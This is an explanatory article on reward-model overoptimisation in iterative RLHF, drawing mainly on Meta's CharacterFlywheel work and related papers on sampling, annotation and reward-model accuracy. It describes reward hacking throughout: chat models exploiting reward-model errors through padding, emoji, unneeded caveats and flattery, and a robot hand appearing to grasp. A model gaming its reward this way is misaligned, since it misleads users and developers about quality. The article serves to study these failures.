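# Reward-model overoptimisation in the iterative improvement of deployed chat models

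## The training loop and how it goes wrong

Developers train a chat model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when, past some point in this training, the scores keep rising but the responses stop improving or get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

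Reward-model overoptimisation is a practical problem for companies that improve a released chat model in rounds. In each round, the company samples the model's conversations, asks people which responses they prefer, fits a reward model to predict those preferences, trains the chat model against it and tests the result on users. The company uses a reward model because it cannot train directly on the outcome it wants, such as users valuing the chat model more. It can measure that outcome roughly, by counting who comes back and how much they write, but it cannot differentiate it. Training a neural network means computing how a small change to each of its billions of parameters would affect the quantity being optimised, then adjusting the parameters accordingly. That calculation cannot be carried through a person's decision about whether to write again tomorrow. Testing versions one at a time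 is a poor substitute, because a week's trial yields a few numbers about a whole model and does not show which replies produced them. The company therefore builds an estimate of the outcome that a computer can evaluate for any single response, and trains the chat model to maximise that estimate.

### The parts of the loop

A chat model has no single fixed answer to a question. At each point in a reply it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. For a conversation $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

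$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The chat model is this distribution $\pi$, which the literature calls a policy. It can give two different replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore depict training as a shift in the distribution of reply quality, with good replies becoming more common and bad ones rarer.

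The company needs people to judge which replies are good. Writing an ideal reply is slow and hard, but choosing the better of two is fairly easy, so most developers ask people to compare two responses to the same conversation and record which one they judge better. These records are called preference data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second reply. The record contains only that choice, so developers can't tell from it whether the user preferred the reply for its correct name or its careful tone.

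From many such records the company fits a reward model, usually by taking a language model, removing its output layer and putting in its place a layer that produces one number, the score $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depend only on the difference in score:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

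Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every response in a conversation changes nothing, and a score of 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response in the same conversation. The score is the proxy reward, which is meant to estimate the response's true quality.

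Training the chat model comes next. The chat model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The whole procedure, from collecting judgements to this last adjustment, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form it maximises the expected score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the one from which training began:

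$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how heavily training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the two models respond, in units called nats. It is zero when they respond identically. Suppose the reference model puts an emoji in 10 per cent of its replies, and training raises that to 50 per cent and changes nothing else. The divergence is then 0.51 nats. If the reference model had used emoji in only one reply in a thousand, the divergence would be 2.76 nats. The penalty is therefore larger for making very rare behaviour common than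 for making common behaviour more common.

The company doesn't know whether the trained model is better for users until it runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the current one, then compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of keen and idle users, so a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the model.

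*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the training loop as an algorithm. In each round, the latest chat model produces two responses to every prompt, and a judge marks the better one. These comparisons are added to those from earlier rounds or replace them. A new reward model learns from the resulting data, and training against this reward model produces the next chat model. Wolf and colleagues collect new comparisons each round because training changes what the chat model writes. The reward model learned from the old chat model's responses, so by the end of a round it is scoring text unlike its training data.

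Developers therefore have to decide how often to collect fresh judgements. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), collecting them too early wastes information still in the old comparisons, while collecting them too late lets the chat model drift to outputs on which the reward model is unreliable.

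### The loop as a climb over unmapped ground

The fullest public account of such a loop in a commercial product comes from Meta, which described its CharacterFlywheel system in March 2026. CharacterFlywheel trains the models behind the social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People chat with these characters for company or amusement, and can also design their own. Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, its general-purpose language model, and produced 15 versions, V1 to V15. Seven came before or at the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Meta says the work ended in April 2025, but its table of versions dates the release of V15 to 25 March, possibly because a one-week test of that version would have run into April.

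Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Engagement breadth is the share of user-periods with any activity, and engagement depth is the average activity of active users. On each measure, Meta reports that seven of the eight releases after launch improved on the model then in service. The exceptions were V8, which fell slightly on breadth, and V12, which fell on depth. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent on breadth and 19.4 per cent on depth. On each measure, five of the seven gains were statistically significant, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is still a good record given that engagement cannot be optimised directly.

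Meta explains its method using a landscape in which each point is a possible chat model and the height is the engagement that model would produce. The company knows the height only at points where it has tested a model on users. It begins by sampling around its current position, gathering conversations and preferences close to what the present model does. The reward model then interpolates between the samples to estimate the surface. The company chooses a direction that goes up on the estimated surface and decides how large a step to take. An A/B test measures the real height at the new position, and the sampling starts again from there.

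All this assumes that engagement changes fairly smoothly from one model to similar ones. If it could rise or fall sharply between nearly identical models, we couldn't use the models we sampled to estimate engagement for those in between.

For a single reply, the assumption has some mathematical backing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified setting in which the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a chat model within $K$ nats of its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in average quality, whatever data it had, and the same argument limits the loss. At 0.02 nats, average quality can change by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, so in this setting a small move from the starting point cannot cause a large drop. At 2 nats the limit is two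 standard deviations, which allows a very large drop.

The hillside analogy makes the procedure look more reliable than it is. A few measured heights describe the ground around a walker fairly well because the walker can move in only two dimensions. A model with 70 billion parameters can change in so many ways that no practical sample covers more than a sliver of them, so what looks like interpolation can easily be extrapolation. The reward model also scores single replies rather than whole models. In Meta's system, training improves only the last reply of a fixed conversation, whereas the A/B test measures what people do over a week of many conversations. The results a given model gets can also change between measurements, as the product changes and different people use it. Meta allows for this and does not credit all of its accumulated growth in engagement to the models.

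### Three faults with one symptom

Sooner or later, a new version scores well with the reward model but disappoints in use. Saying that the reward model was wrong conflates three faults that need different fixes.

The simplest of the three problems is poor fit, in which the reward model fails to predict even the kind of judgement it was trained on. For example, when a user asks who South Africa's president is, it scores "Jacob Zuma" above "Cyril Ramaphosa", although people shown such pairs reliably choose the correct name. The cause can be too few comparisons, careless labels, or a reward model too small for the task. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, whatever their size. Poor fit is also the easiest of the three to catch, because the company can hold back some of its comparisons from training and check the model's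 scores against them.

A reward model that passes this check can still be overoptimised. Suppose careful-sounding replies tended to win the comparisons, and the reward model learned to give higher scores to replies that advise the user to verify the facts. Training reinforces that advice, and soon the chat model answers "What is two plus two?" with "Four" and a paragraph urging the user to consult an expert. No one ever compared replies like that, because the old model never wrote them. The reward model's scores for them are therefore guesses, and training favours replies whose scores are too high. Casper and colleagues observe that the region where a reward model is inaccurate "is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The documented production case is Meta's V12, which the company's reward model for user conversations rated far above its predecessor.

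It is tempting to regard overoptimisation as poor fit with the volume turned up. An argument of Gao and colleagues tells against that. Let the score be the true quality $X$ plus random error $Z$, independent of it, with both following bell curves. Choosing responses with higher scores then still means choosing better ones on average, and of every extra point of score the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

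is real improvement. If error varies as much as quality does, half of each apparent gain is real. Progress is slower than the scores suggest, but it never goes into reverse. In their experiments true quality did go into reverse, so either the errors were not of this well-behaved kind or something besides random error was at work. Errors that grow as the chat model leaves familiar ground would fit that description.

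Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits keeps getting more accurate on its training examples without getting better at new ones. In overoptimisation, performance on the true objective first improves and then declines as the model's score on the measure being optimised rises.

More comparisons let a chat model move further before overoptimisation sets in, but the gain is slow. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the distance the model can usefully move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats. They report that this relationship fitted their experiments well, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of a human judge.

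The remaining fault is a wrong target, which can occur even when the reward model predicts people's preferences accurately. For example, a user asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan. Praise wins the comparison and brings the user back the next day. The reward model correctly predicts this, and the chat model learns to praise hopeless plans. Casper and colleagues explain that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. They cite an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In chat models the fault usually appears as flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

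Whether a target is wrong depends on which goal it is judged against. In a system like Meta's, the score is a proxy for an annotator's preference, the preference is a proxy for users' engagement, and engagement, if the company cares about its users, is a proxy for some good the chat does them. If an annotator enjoys a witty reply that ordinary users find tiresome, the annotator's preference is a wrong target for engagement, and an A/B test will show this. But the same test can't show whether engagement is a wrong target for users' good, so a model that brings people back more often and leaves them worse off would still pass.

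New comparisons can largely distinguish these faults. If the reward model disagrees with people on pairs of responses from the old chat model that were held out of the fitting, the fit is poor, and more labels or a larger reward model should help. If it agrees with people on those pairs but not on pairs from the newly trained model, the chat model has moved beyond the range where the reward model is accurate. The remedy is to change the chat model less in each round or to collect comparisons of the new model's responses. Agreement on both sets, together with unwanted results, suggests that the target itself is wrong. More comparisons won't fix that, since they would come from the same sort of judgement. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about reward models in general, arguing that human approval supplies both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together.

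This limits what the laboratory evidence can show. To avoid the expense of human judges, Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues all use a large "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the comparisons and to judge whether the chat model improved. Wolf and colleagues found, encouragingly, that overoptimisation tended to shrink over four rounds, though it never quite disappeared. But because the same gold model provides both the labels and the final scores, these experiments can't show whether its preferences were the wrong target.

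## Collecting conversations and preferences around the current model

A reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data, so each round begins with choosing which conversations to train on. A popular chat model produces far more conversations than a company can label. Most of a random sample would be routine greetings, long conversations and a few popular characters, so companies adjust the sample deliberately, and each adjustment can introduce its own distortion.

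### Selecting from the traffic

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects its sample of conversations from two sources. Data vendors, user researchers and content specialists chat with each finished version of the model through an internal interface and give targeted feedback. Public use supplies millions more conversations, which Meta cuts down in three stages.

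Meta first uses rules and models to find high-risk identifiers, so that nothing identifying a person reaches annotators or training, and screens the traffic with safety classifiers. If it drops conversations that contain identifiers instead of redacting them, the reward model will probably learn least about the most personal conversations, even though users will keep having them.

The next stage removes near-duplicates. A model called DRAMA-1B converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Meta groups the embeddings into clusters and discards prompts that lie very close to others. Otherwise annotators would spend much of their time on variants of "hi, how are you?". But pruning makes common requests look rarer than they are. If 900 of 1,000 messages are greetings, and pruning leaves 50 greetings and 80 other messages, the share of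 greetings falls from 90 per cent to 38 per cent.

Meta then uses stratified sampling, dividing the conversations into groups and drawing a set share of the sample from each. The shares match either the original traffic or targets that Meta sets. At least 10 per cent of the sample must be first turns. Every user sees a first reply, but if a typical conversation contained 30 replies, only about 3 per cent of randomly drawn replies would be first ones. Bad first replies would also be hard to detect in the traffic, because users who dislike them leave.

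No character may account for more than 3 per cent of the conversations, however popular it is. Without this cap, the chat model could learn the manner of a few popular characters and use it for all the others. The drawback is that many of the users whose engagement Meta's A/B tests measure may be talking to those popular characters, so the capped data may underrepresent their conversations.

Meta also balances the sample by language, region, conversation length and the user's goal. Hindi shows why language matters. The chat model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added Hindi examples to the chat model's training. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

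### What annotators compare

Annotators see the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far and the responses to judge. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation and judge only the last response. In live-chat annotation, they talk to the character themselves and judge its responses after every turn. Depending on the task, they rank two responses by how engaging they are, answer questions about quality or rewrite poor responses. Meta changed the questions over time but always asked whether a response refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase.

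Static annotation covers situations that real users got into, and several people can easily judge the same pair, but annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. Someone who writes "my boss is a monster" may want advice or just a joke, and the transcript may not show which. In live chat, annotators know what they wanted, and the current model wrote the earlier replies. However, these annotators choose their own topics and are paid to keep talking when an ordinary user would have left. Meta's reward models also predicted live-chat judgements less accurately than static ones.

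Live chat is better suited to looking for particular failures. In a separate exercise, Meta asked annotators to mildly challenge characters to see whether they kept to their instructions. Annotators marked responses that broke the character's description, and wrote a better response when both alternatives failed.

Each comparison needs two responses. Meta either samples them from a pool of chat models or uses expert-written prompts that lead a model to reason about a reply and rewrite it. Responses sampled from the current model are similar to those that will be compared during training. Rewriting can produce good responses that the current model would almost never give, but the further these are from its usual behaviour, the less useful they are for judging small changes to that behaviour.

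Meta then discards pairs whose responses differ too much in, for example, length or number of emoji. Suppose people choose the longer response in 70 per cent of pairs, often because it contains more of interest. A reward model given only which response was longer would fit these choices best by scoring the longer one $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points higher. Training could then raise the score by adding padding. When the two responses are about equally long, length can't explain the choice, so the reward model has to rely on other differences between them.

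This filtering works only for features someone has thought to measure. It also removes examples that could teach a reward model when a much longer reply is too long. Meta's controls did not prevent a sharp rise in emoji use in V11 and V12. The company then changed its annotation guidelines and data mix. Preference data may not have been the only cause, because chat models also copy the style of earlier turns.

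### Recent prompts against old ones

Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same chat model, once with prompts from the latest model's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. A prompt here means everything before the reply being trained, including the character's instructions and the earlier turns. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more engagement depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth than the other. For comparison, the whole V14 release raised depth by 11.2 per cent.

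The result is consistent with the argument for sampling close to the current model. Meta's training changes only the last reply, so if an older model wrote the earlier turns, the new model is trained to continue conversations that it would no longer have.

But recent prompts differ from old ones in other ways. Users' interests change, new characters become popular, and Meta added image generation from V9 onwards, so recent prompts are more like the conversations in the A/B test, regardless of which model wrote the replies. The reward model may also be more accurate on recent prompts. Nie and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the two gains and do not say how old the older prompts were.

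Meta's release tests could provide a cleaner comparison. The new and current models typically each serve 10 per cent of traffic during the same week. Training two copies of a chat model, one on each group's prompts, would keep the date, product and mix of users the same. Any difference between the copies would then come from which model had written the earlier replies. If there were none, a company could start its next round with fresh conversations from the old model, without waiting for the new one to build up traffic.

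### Choosing prompts with room to improve

When choosing among recent prompts for training, developers often look for ones the model handles badly. A common shortcut is to pick those whose responses have the lowest average score. Meta found this unreliable because scores are not comparable between conversations, and a low average need not mean poor replies. In Meta's data, longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and selecting by average score over-represented roleplay and romance prompts fourfold.

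Meta instead generates several responses to each prompt and favours prompts whose scores vary most. In another passage, Nie and colleagues describe choosing prompts with either low scores or high variance, so Meta may have kept some of the older method. Here is an invented example with four responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Turn 40 of a pirate roleplay | −2.1, −2.0, −2.0, −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.005 |
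| "I failed my driving test, cheer me up" | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Selecting by lowest average score would pick the pirate prompt. But its best reply scores only 0.2 points higher than its worst, so under the Bradley–Terry model the best reply has a 55 per cent chance of being preferred. For the driving-test prompt, the difference is four points and the chance is 98 per cent.

Variance matters because training works by comparing responses. For one prompt, the direction that raises the expected score fastest is

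$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for that prompt. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the scores are equal, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) contains a proof that when a reward model's scores vary little across the starting model's responses, both the proxy reward and the true quality rise slowly. Selecting prompts by variance is also an established method: *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes earlier work that samples prompts in proportion to it.

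Another reason to avoid low-variance prompts is that some training algorithms rescale the scores. Meta later adopted a variant of one such algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, which subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces a response. The best pirate reply would have an advantage of 1.41 and the best driving-test reply only 1.26, even though the pirate replies have nearly equal scores. Leaving out the pirate prompt keeps training from magnifying a trivial difference.

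Nie and colleagues treat variance as a sign of difficulty, which is only partly right. *VCRL* (2025) discusses tasks where each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its scores is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. High variance therefore identifies prompts that the model sometimes handles well. Selecting by variance will leave out a prompt if every response to it is equally bad. An annotator's rewrite may help more there, because it supplies a good response that the model did not produce.

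High variance can also mean that the reward model is wrong. Pan and colleagues describe four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful response scored 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20. The average was 9, so the useful response had an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one had 1.66. These figures imply a variance of about 44, with more than two-thirds of it due to the bad response. Selecting by variance would give this prompt high priority, and training on it would make the model worse.

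A company can look for such errors by scoring each response with several reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with identical configurations gave different scores to the same response. If several models agree that the driving-test replies differ greatly in quality, the prompt is a good candidate for training. If they disagree about which reply is best, people should judge the replies first. Models that learned from the same data can agree and still be wrong, since they may all have learned to reward padding.

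Meta cites *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) to support its preference for high-variance prompts, but that paper measures a different kind of variance, which is how much several reward models disagree about a single response. Sun and colleagues keep the half of the responses with the most disagreement, then the half of those with the most influence on training. They have GPT-4 rescore this quarter and train the reward models on the new scores. Their method finds where the reward model needs correcting, whereas Meta uses variance to decide where to train the chat model. Meta reports no check of its high-variance prompts against human judgement.

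### Choosing pairs for people to judge

Human judgements are expensive, so it matters which pairs of responses people compare. Liu and colleagues describe active learning, in which a company uses the labels it already has to choose the next comparison. The company can choose the prompt, the two responses and even the annotator.

Statistical theory gives one answer about which pairs are most informative. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that the information in one comparison is proportional to

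$$p(1-p)\,g g^{\top}, \qquad g=\nabla_\theta r(x,y_a)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_b).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer $y_a$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The vector $g$ measures how differently the two scores would respond to a change in those parameters. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, but only about 0.02 when one scores four points higher, because people's preference is then almost certain. Two nearly identical responses also provide little information, because $g$ is close to zero. The most informative pairs are similar in quality but different in kind, such as a joke and a sympathetic question that are equally good replies to the failed driving test.

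Feng and colleagues turn this into a way of generating pairs. Half the time, both responses come from the current model. Otherwise, they come from two altered versions of it, made by combining its logits $h_\pi$, the raw numbers that it converts into token probabilities, with those of the reference model:

$$(1+\tau)h_\pi-\tau h_{\mathrm{ref}} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\tau)h_\pi+\tau h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

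If training has made jokes more common, one version contains slightly more jokes than the current model would produce, and the other slightly fewer. People's choices between them show whether training should continue in that direction. Generating a pair takes about 50% more compute than ordinary sampling, but needs no extra labels.

The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to supply the labels and trained the chat model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the second of two rounds, PILAF matched the final scores of the other sampling methods with about 40 per cent less training. It also ended 25 nats from the reference model, compared with 35 for ordinary sampling. It made no difference in the first round because the current and reference models were still the same.

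Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour close comparisons, but only where it is still unclear which response people prefer. If the estimated lead is between 1 and 5 points for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.7 for another, they would label the second pair, because the first already has a clear winner even though its estimate is less precise. In an idealised problem with 100 unrelated comparisons, one of them a near-tie with a lead of 0.1, their theory implies around 200 labels, compared with 10,000 for a method that targets the least precise estimate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But misidentifying the better of two nearly equal replies usually does little harm, and Zhao and Jun do not establish how much the better reward model improves the final chat model.

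Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* from response pairs with a large difference in quality. They generated responses with 30 language models, used various rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had an AI judge label each pair. They then trained a chat model with DPO and a separate reward model on each rule's pairs. The table shows the gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the chat model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

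| Pair chosen | Chat-model gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Least certain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For the chat model, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large differences worked better than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give a less noisy signal than choices between two strong answers. The advantage was smaller for the reward model. Random pairs did well, and the gap between random pairs and the least certain pairs was within the experiment's noise.

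The experiment is evidence against choosing two strong responses that are hard to tell apart, but it did not test Zhao and Jun's rule. The least-certain rule in the table does not account for whether the likely winner is already clear, which is their objection to such methods. Large differences are also easier to find among 30 models of very different ability than among several replies from one chat model. The reward-model results are more relevant to a company that fits a separate reward model, as Meta does, and they give less reason to abandon random pairs.

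A company should set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing, whichever selection rule it uses. Active selection fills the data with unusually close or lopsided comparisons, so a reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary replies.

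## Fitting a reward model and testing where it can be trusted

Once the comparisons are collected, the company holds some back for testing and fits a reward model to the rest. Fitting the model is routine, but judging how far to trust its scores is harder, because its measured accuracy depends on which responses people compared and how many people judged each pair. Even a reward model with high accuracy may not be good for training the chat model.

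### From choices to scores

Each training example contains a conversation $x$, the response that a person chose, $y_c$, and the one they rejected, $y_r$. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model means adjusting the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

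Suppose a user writes that they have burned dinner, and the reward model scores a joke at 1.4 and a cooking tip at 0.6. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the joke is 69 per cent. If the annotator chose the joke, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator chose the tip, it is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones.

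When a pair of responses has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. Long training can therefore produce large score differences based on one person's choice. To avoid this, developers have usually made only one pass through the preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, a public test of reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that this precaution is not always needed, since eight of the 18 best reward models they trained used two passes. The starting model also mattered. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher in mathematics than Llama-based ones ten times the size.

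### Scoring one response or comparing two

The model described so far is pointwise, meaning that it scores one response at a time. A pairwise model reads the conversation and both responses together and produces a single number $s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)$. The probability that $y_0$ is better is $\sigma(s_\theta)$, and the loss is

$$-\big[t\log\sigma(s_\theta) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s_\theta))\big],$$

where $t$ is 1 if people preferred $y_0$ and 0 if they preferred $y_1$. Meta puts the better response in a random position, so that the model can't do well by always favouring the first.

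A pairwise model reads both responses together, which makes some differences easier to detect. If one reply calls the user's dog Rex and the other calls it Max, the mismatch shows which detail to check against the conversation. In an experiment on annotator agreement described below, Meta's pairwise models were more accurate than its pointwise models in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

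Meta nevertheless trained its chat model on the pointwise scores. Nie and colleagues do not explain why, but the reason may be that the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's score with the group's average and so requires a score for every response. A pointwise model can score eight responses in eight evaluations. A pairwise model would have to compare 28 pairs, and the results might be circular, with the joke beating the tip, the tip beating a question and the question beating the joke.

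Evaluation compares only two responses per prompt, one from the new chat model and one from the old, so a pairwise model needs little compute. Meta calculates win rates with both the pairwise and pointwise models to guard against overoptimisation. Training has raised the pointwise scores partly by exploiting the pointwise model's errors, so its scores for the new chat model are probably too high. The pairwise model did not guide the training and may not share those errors. This check is only partial, though, because Meta built both models from Llama 3.1 70B and fitted both to its preference data.

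### Accuracy on older and newer batches

Whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived, Meta added it to all the earlier data and refitted its preference model. Nie and colleagues report how four successive pointwise models did on four batches from late 2024. The table gives the proportion of live-chat pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher; guessing would give 0.5.

| Latest batch in training | 23 Sept. test | 18 Oct. test | 18 Nov. test | 29 Dec. test |
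|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 September | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| 18 October | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| 18 November | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
| 29 December | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

Each row shows where one reward model is reliable, and accuracy drops sharply on batches newer than its training data. The November model scored 0.546 on the December batch, which it had not been trained on. Its successor, whose training data included that batch, scored 0.669 on it. Accuracy on older batches held steady or rose slightly, so adding the new batch did not make the reward model worse on earlier ones. Accuracy on static annotations was higher but followed the same pattern, with 0.72 to 0.74 on the newest batch in training and 0.56 to 0.62 on later ones.

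These figures are a strong argument against using an old reward model to train a new chat model. Of 100 live-chat pairs from the December batch, the November reward model would rank about 55 correctly, and its successor 67. With the older model, much of the training signal would be noise, and if its errors shared a pattern, such as scoring replies with emoji too highly, training would reinforce that pattern.

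The table can't show why accuracy drops. The chat models changed between batches, but so did the product and its users. The September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, which is odd if the cause is steady drift in the chat models. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test pairs out of training. If training included those pairs, memorisation explains part of the jump from 0.546 to 0.669 and part of the steady accuracy on old batches.

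*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes a more controlled experiment with five reward models that differed only in where their training pairs came from. Some pairs were responses sampled from the chat model about to be trained, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. A single gold reward model labelled all the pairs, so changes in taste or in the product can't explain the results.

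| Training pairs from the chat model | Accuracy on its responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 |

The reward model that was most accurate on other models' responses was the least accurate on those of the chat model it was supposed to train. Reward models with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. Taking a quarter of the pairs from UltraFeedback only slightly reduced accuracy on the chat model's own responses.

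A company that wants to reuse a reward model can therefore sample pairs of responses from the new chat model, have people judge them and measure the reward model's accuracy. With 400 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about five percentage points, so an accuracy of 0.546 could be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about three points, which is just enough to distinguish 0.546 from chance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) recommends collecting more responses to each prompt rather than more prompts when the labelling budget is fixed.

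### When annotators disagree

Low accuracy can also come from the labels. If two people would often disagree about which reply is more engaging, no reward model can match a single person's choices very closely.

Meta tested how much this matters, using preference pairs sampled from user traffic. Three annotators judged each pair independently, and Nie and colleagues made three training sets from the judgements. The first kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second kept every judgement, including contradictory ones, and the third kept each pair once, with a label picked at random from the three. The researchers tested the reward models on two sets of pairs, one with a single random label per pair and one with only unanimous pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

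| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, not trained | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All three labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The baseline does better than chance, so it was presumably an existing reward model that had not been trained on these pairs. Training on the unanimous pairs did not improve the pointwise model's score on the single-label test, but it raised the score on the unanimous test by four points. A company with only single labels might have discarded a better reward model.

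Some of this is dilution. If the baseline did no better than chance on pairs that divided the annotators, its two scores imply that about 54 per cent of pairs were unanimous. A gain of four points on the unanimous pairs, and none on the rest, would then appear as about two points on the single-label test. Sampling error could easily hide a gain that small, and Nie and colleagues do not give the size of the test sets. Under the same assumption, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score only about 85 per cent on the single-label test, because on a divided pair a randomly picked label disagrees with the majority a third of the time.

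A test limited to pairs on which annotators were unanimous has its own bias, since it leaves out the close calls. Annotators often disagree about which of two good replies to the same message is better, and a chat model that is already good produces many such pairs. The test is still useful for deciding which of two reward models is better, but a score of 71 per cent on it is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

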